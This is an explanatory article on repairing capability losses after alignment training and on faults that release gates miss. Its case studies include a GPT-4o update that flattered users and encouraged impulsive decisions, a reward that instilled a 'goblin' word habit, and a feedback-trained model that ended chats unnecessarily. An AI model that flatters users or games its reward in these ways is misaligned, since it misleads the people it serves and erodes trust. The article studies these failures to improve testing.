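A simpler approach is to raise $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, to keep the model closer to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, without any pretraining text. Even with $\beta$ at 100 times its usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. On the same model, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more restored both scores with a much smaller loss of reward.

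Measuring the penalty from the supervised checkpoint or from GPT-3 itself gave similar results. The penalty may have only an indirect effect on reading or translation because it applies only to answers to the training prompts. It discourages changes in how the model talks to customers, where the developer wants them. The pretraining text gives the model direct practice at predicting a much wider range of material.

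A stronger penalty can still help if the developer accepts less alignment. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* compares models trained with DPO at five values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5. Higher values usually preserved more general ability and gave smaller gains on preference data.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint offers a similar trade and needs nothing beyond storage, but it works only if the damage came late. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model's reading and translation scores kept falling as its reward rose, so going back to any earlier checkpoint to recover them would have meant accepting a lower reward. The model's common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. In Yuan's experiment, routing had already worsened within the first 20 steps, so stopping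 early would have limited the loss but not prevented it.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

The model before alignment has the skill and the model after alignment has the preferred behavior. Lin and colleagues showed that a developer can combine them by averaging their parameters:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

$\theta_0$ contains the parameters before reinforcement learning and $\theta_1$ those after it. If a parameter is 0.40 before and 0.60 after, an equal mix sets it to 0.50. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. Averaging fine-tuned models was already established in image recognition, and Lin and colleagues were early to test it as a remedy for the alignment tax.

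Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In each round of training, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model chose the best answer to each, and the model trained on those. The team then plotted reward against scores for reading, common sense and translation. The points for different values of $\alpha$ form a trade-off curve. At a given reward, averaging preserved more of the skills than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, penalties on parameter changes and training only a small set of added parameters. It also did better than a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

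Reading was the only area where mixing in pretraining text did better than averaging. Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, but that was still a tiny fraction of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, so the sample may have missed some skills. The result does not show that averaging would have beaten OpenAI's larger mix on a larger model.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment. Under the formula above, that would give the aligned model a weight of 20%. But in their plots, the reward stays near its maximum for values from 0.2 to 0.4, which would make more sense if 0.2 were the earlier model's weight. A developer should test several ratios instead of copying the number.

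Researchers only partly understand why averaging works. The team argues that both models use similar low-level features, such as representations of words, and that combining two versions makes those features more reliable. Their finding that averaging only the lowest third of the layers sometimes improved both the reward and the reading score supports this. A refined version of the method uses a different ratio for each third of the model. On Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model, it produced small gains in both measures, raising the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3%.

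Later work found other benefits of averaging. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that averaging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version restored calibration, meaning the model's confidence better matched how often it was right. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes how developers used averaging to limit forgetting while teaching models Wolof, a West African language. After preference training, their best mix was equal parts of the original model, the supervised checkpoint and the final model.

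The training method may affect how well averaging works. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), researchers merged models they had trained for different tasks. Merging lowered instruction-following scores by 28.7% for models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 0.3 to 2.6% for models trained with reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect, because a developer repairing a candidate merges two stages of one model rather than models trained for different tasks.

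### Choosing less disruptive preference data

The preference data itself can be part of the problem. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* proposes scoring every preference pair for risk before training and keeping only the pairs with the lowest scores. One part of the score uses the gap between the starting model's average log-probabilities per token for the two answers:

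$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_0(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_0(y_l\mid x)$$

If $\Delta$ is large and positive, the model already favors the preferred answer, so training on the pair changes the parameters but teaches the model little. If $\Delta$ is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong preference for the rejected answer. The score therefore penalizes pairs whose $\Delta$ is far from zero. It also penalizes pairs whose answers differ greatly in length or whose vocabulary resembles that of the general benchmarks.

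To test the first part alone, the researchers sorted a dataset into fifths by $\Delta$-based risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. Training on the safest fifth lowered the average score on five capability benchmarks by 0.08 points, while training on the riskiest lowered it by 3.48. The riskiest fifth also improved alignment less, by 1.75 points compared with 3.33 for the safest. The pairs' similarity to the benchmarks had no consistent effect on forgetting, but the model learned less about preferences from the pairs with the most overlap.

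The full method kept 5% of the pairs. These are the results for the same model when it trained on preferences for harmless answers:

| Training data | Average capability loss | Gain on held-out preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Selected 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Nearly all the protection against capability loss came from using less data, since a random 5% of the data preserved capability almost as well as carefully selected pairs. Selection mainly increased the alignment gain. It mattered more for capability when the model trained on preferences for helpful answers, where the loss was 0.86 points with selected pairs and 2.09 with random ones.

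The method takes little compute because scoring the pairs requires at most one pass of the data through the starting model. The evidence has two weaknesses. The gain is in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which doesn't show that people would like what it writes. The researchers also tuned the method on parts of the five benchmark datasets and tested it on the remaining questions, so a developer would need a separate benchmark to see whether other skills benefit.

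### Removing the harmful part of each update

Training damages another skill when the two losses pull the parameters in conflicting directions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to remove the conflict at each step. They compute gradients on small samples of the skills they want to protect, then subtract from the safety gradient $g$ any part that points along those directions:

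$$\tilde g=g-\sum_{j}(g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

The $u_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected gradients. Suppose there are two parameters, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and the protected direction is (1, 0). Then the projected gradient is (0, 4). The step still improves safety but, to a first approximation, no longer affects the protected loss.

The approximation holds only for small steps, and the protected directions change as the model changes. Sun and colleagues recomputed them every five steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning. They used two directions, one from general helpfulness data and one from data about truthfulness. In their DPO tests, 100 to 200 examples of each were enough. When they protected only helpfulness, the model's score on a test of factual recall remained well below its original level. The method protects the skills a developer thinks to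 include, so a model might still fail the gate on a skill that was left out.

Projection increased the time for supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Fine-tuning with general instruction data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Comparing the repairs

Most studies test a repair on their own model and data, so their results are hard to compare. Sun and colleagues compare repairs more fairly by applying several to the same two models, with 10,000 safety training examples. The mixed-in data was another 10,000 examples of general instructions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices.

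These are results after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests broad knowledge. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Version | Llama 8B: StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | Qwen 7B: StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
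| No repair | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Weight averaging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| General data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| LoRA | 99.9 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 |
| Gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

Projection kept much more of the safety gain than averaging did. On Llama, averaging recovered more of the instruction-following score than projection did. On Qwen, projection nearly restored instruction following but left MMLU 2.9 points below its starting value, a larger drop than with no repair. LoRA did the most damage, although people often expect it to limit forgetting because it trains few parameters.

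With a tolerance of two points on both IFEval and MMLU, every version in the table would fail the gate on both models. The repairs reduced the tax, but not reliably to the level that published gates allow. The table contains only one result for each method, so a different averaging ratio might have done better.

Sun and colleagues also report an overall score, which on Llama is 33.0% with projection and 19.7% with no repair. It averages the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a small change from a very low starting score has a large effect. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, accuracy was 1.9% before training, 0.3% with no repair and 3.3% with projection. Without SimpleQA, no repair would have the higher overall score. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual benchmarks.

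The table leaves out pretraining text and preference-data selection. Putting all the repairs side by side therefore requires results from different studies:

| Repair | What it requires | Measured cost | Largest model in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text in reinforcement learning | Pretraining data and twice the training time | Some reward and truthfulness, little change in human preference | 175 billion parameters |
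| Stronger KL penalty in reinforcement learning | A new training run | A large loss of reward, without full recovery | 3 billion |
| Earlier checkpoint | A saved checkpoint | Some reward | 3 billion |
| Weight averaging | Both sets of parameters, no training | Some reward or safety, depending on the ratio | 8 billion |
| Preference-data selection | Scoring the data and a new training run | No clear loss on preference data | 8 billion |
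| Gradient projection | About 60% more training time in one test | Some safety on one of two models | 8 billion |

The weight-averaging entry covers only the tests by Lin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. Among the results cited here, only those for the pretraining mix come from a very large model, and that model dates from 2022. Results from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer may not apply to the largest current models, particularly because model size has not reliably predicted how much capability a model loses.

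Weight averaging is usually the sensible repair to try first, because a developer can make and test a new average without another training run. If averaging loses too much of the alignment gain, the developer can use the diagnosis to choose another repair. A developer with access to pretraining data can mix it into training to protect a broad range of skills, while projection suits a few known skills that have good reference data.

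### Keeping the old model and testing the new one again

If no repair works, the developer can keep the current model in service. Users lose nothing they had, and the team has time to find the cause. OpenAI used the same fallback after a release when it rolled back a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

A developer who keeps the old model also keeps its faults. The Llama model in the table scored 56.6 on StrongReject before safety training and 99.9 after. A developer whose current model had that weakness might reasonably accept a drop in instruction following to fix it. The developer could also release the candidate for most requests and send the affected task, such as extracting figures from contracts, to the old model. This requires running two models and identifying which one should handle each request, but it avoids giving up the whole update because of one lost skill.

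A repaired model has to pass the whole gate again, including the benchmarks that the failed version passed. It must also be retested for preference and safety, since a repair that moves the model back toward its earlier state can undo the improvements that justified the release. For example, averaging lowered Llama's StrongReject score by 17 points.

The gate should also use new questions, because each averaging ratio tested on the old ones is another chance to pass by luck. The same caution applies to InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues tested values of the pretraining coefficient on SQuADv2 and DROP. The recovery on HellaSwag and translation is therefore better evidence that the repair protected skills in general.

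## Faults that capability gates miss

A candidate model can pass every benchmark in a capability gate and still be a bad release. A well-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

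### How the GPT-4o update passed review

OpenAI builds each ChatGPT update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since people sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so only a test of the combined model could have revealed the problem.

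OpenAI did review the combined model. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and OpenAI released the one known internally as HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Stage of review | What it examines | Result for HH |
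|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, among the best of the candidates |
| Expert spot checks | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse, plus answers about subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and returned more often |

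In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares how they respond.

None of these stages included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged the behavior, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had tests for deception and false statements but used them mainly to track progress, not to block launches.

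The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By either account, OpenAI knew that some experts had doubts, and it launched the model because the users in the A/B test liked it.

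The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The earlier system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

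The restored version was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Even a sycophancy test would therefore have understated the problem unless it compared HH with a fixed older release as well as the model in service.

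### Why the A/B test repeated the reward's mistake

The thumbs-up reward and the A/B test both measured what users liked, so they missed the same faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update makes answers less useful, which lowers users' ratings by 2 points, but also more flattering, which raises them by 5. The reward and the A/B result both rise by 3 points. More data can't fix this overoptimization against live users, because testing a hundred times as many users would make the A/B estimate ten times as precise but leave it at 3.

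Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this preference in two experiments (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one, 804 participants read about a conflict between people and saw either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

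Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But it left them more convinced that they were right, and it reduced their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. The sycophantic model would have won an A/B test that counted ratings and return visits. The experiments measured reactions right after a single session, so they don't show whether people would still prefer the sycophantic model after several months. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

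*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another live test, in which models were trained to earn the "love" reactions that users can leave on messages. A moderately trained version received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and an aggressively trained one received 28% more. But when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the aggressively trained version had started to end chats unnecessarily.

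A test for sycophancy needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, all of them posts where the forum had decided that the writer did. On average, 11 language models told the writer they had not behaved badly 51% of the time. The forum's verdicts probably reflect American norms, but a gate could still use them to detect a large change in sycophancy.

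The gate should also set an absolute limit on how often a candidate wrongly sides with the writer. Under a purely relative rule, a candidate that does so half the time would pass if the reference model does the same.

Sycophancy tests were feasible before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, agrees that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. OpenAI could not have judged from a score alone how much flattery was too much.

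### A habit that no one thought to measure

A developer can write a sycophancy test because sycophancy is a known problem, but other changes are too odd to anticipate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. No benchmark score fell. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words asked the team to count them.

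The cause was a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only to answers with it. Later training on the model's own outputs could then reinforce the habit.

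OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblins. Employees noticed them immediately when they tried the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and added an instruction to suppress them.

A simple comparison could have found this earlier. The developer has the old and new models answer the same sample of real prompts, then lists the words and phrases whose frequency has changed most, so no one has to know in advance to look for "goblin".

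OpenAI has since piloted a related check, described in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. The company took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and automatically labeled the results for safety-relevant behavior. Labeling can detect flattery phrased in ordinary words, which a word count would miss, but it covers only the behaviors that someone has chosen to label.

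### Testing a different model from the one released

A test result is useful only if it comes from the model that people will get. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the result of one model, Maverick, on LMArena. People on that site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported that Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He later added that the score of 1,417 belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released.

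LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version had given longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted its ranking for style. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena criticized Meta for not making clear that it had customized the model for human preference, and announced a change to its leaderboard policies.

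The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had similar scores. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also found 27 private Meta variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch. Publishing only the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, for the same reason that testing many checkpoints makes it likely that one will pass a gate by luck.

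Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later acknowledged that the published results were "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known the details firsthand.

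A developer can prevent this mismatch by storing a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters and settings with every test result. The release software can then block any model whose fingerprint doesn't match. Users need the same information, because a company that knows it tested two versions can still publish the better result.

Even a ranking of the correct version would have given little information about some skills, such as understanding long texts. In Fiction.live's test of long-story comprehension, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly with 120,000 tokens of text, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta attributed uneven early results to services that had not yet set up the models properly, so the 28.1% may understate Maverick's ability.

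### Changes outside the model's weights

Users can also get worse results when the model has not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes in the software around the model.

One such fault came from a new instruction in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing and shipped the instruction on April 16. It then investigated further by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

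The drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, although Anthropic gives no error margins. A loss of this size is easy to miss. If 3% means three percentage points and the two versions give different results on 15% of questions, a paired test needs about 1,000 questions to detect the loss 80% of the time. The questions must also require the kind of work the change disrupts. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests for each model whenever it changes the Claude Code prompt. These tests would probably have stopped the length limit, because the evaluation that revealed the drop already existed.

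Another change was meant to save time by deleting the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software delete that reasoning on every later turn instead, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and trials by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most of the company's command-line sessions. More benchmark questions would have helped only if a test left a session idle and then resumed it. Anthropic plans for more of its staff to use the exact version the public uses.

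The remaining change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic's tests had shown that this slightly reduced intelligence but made waits much shorter on most tasks. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. It had measured the loss in intelligence but misjudged how much users would mind. It could have tested that judgment by letting users compare the two settings on their own work before changing everyone's default.

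### A loss in a skill that was not the priority

At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his reply: "I think we just screwed that up." Altman said OpenAI had decided, for good reason, to put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity, the company sometimes neglects one thing when it focuses on another.

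OpenAI chose this priority deliberately, but Altman did not say whether the company had measured the decline in writing before launch and accepted it. The size of the decline is also unclear, since the evidence is user complaints and his admission. Futurism cites a reviewer who also found a flatter tone and worse translation, but one reviewer's impressions are weak evidence about a model that millions of people use.

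People could have compared the two models' writing on the same requests, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The comparison should include the earlier model that writes best as well as the latest version, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 after GPT-4.5. If the candidate loses, OpenAI could still release it for its coding ability, but it would have to record the loss and could tell users to keep using the older model for prose.

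### Slower rollouts

Some faults will get past any set of tests, and a gradual rollout limits how many people they reach. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic update. If the company had limited the update to 5% of them for the first weekend, at most 25 million people would have received it.

But OpenAI had already given HH to a small group of users in the A/B test, and they had liked it. A longer trial would have helped only if OpenAI had looked at something other than ratings and return visits, such as written complaints or a sample of conversations. Some harms also take longer than a weekend to appear. To detect growing dependence on a chatbot, a company would have to keep a comparison group on the old version for weeks or months.

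The Claude Code case shows how hard it can be to interpret user reports. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable. These measures will be most informative if it introduces one change at a time.

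### Should experts be able to block a release?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B results look good. It planned an early test for users who want to give direct feedback.

Expert testers can notice faults that no one has defined yet. In the GPT-4o case, they were the only part of the review that gave a warning, and OpenAI employees spotted GPT-5.5's goblins at once. Experienced testers can also recognize flattery in an answer that ordinary users may enjoy.

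The case for a veto is weaker than these successes suggest, because a correct warning that managers ignored becomes news, while a false alarm usually does not. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to models that turn out to be fine. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates have a serious fault in their behavior, and the experts object to 8 of those but also to 27 of the 90 sound ones. They would catch most of the bad candidates, yet only 8 of their 35 objections, or 23%, would be right. (These numbers are invented.)

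Hands-on testing is also subjective, since two people may try different things and reach different conclusions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly half of them AI experts, about "vibe-testing", or judging a model by using it. Of the 51, 82% had done it, most often by trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. The volunteers came from social media, so this figure probably overstates how common the practice is. OpenAI's spot checks are similar, and the company says they depend partly on "judgment and taste".

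Experts are poorly suited to finding small losses. If a change makes a model fail three more tasks in every hundred, a tester who tries 50 tasks will see one or two extra failures and could easily attribute them to chance. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day and did not at first reproduce the problems that customers reported. Expert testing also takes a lot of time. OpenAI's testers spend a significant amount of it on each new model, and the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

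A temporary hold keeps most of the benefit of a veto with fewer drawbacks. An expert who objects has to describe the behavior and give examples. The team then has a few days to test for it on new prompts, with reviewers who don't know which model wrote each answer. For HH, the team could have tested the objection "too eager to validate the user" on a few hundred disputes in which the user was clearly wrong. If the test finds nothing, the release goes ahead. If the team can't design a test in time, someone still has to use their judgment to decide.

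That person should not be responsible for the numbers that the release would improve. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a memo that the head of ChatGPT circulated in October 2025, six months after the rollback. One of its goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year, and HH had won its A/B test partly because more people came back to it each day.
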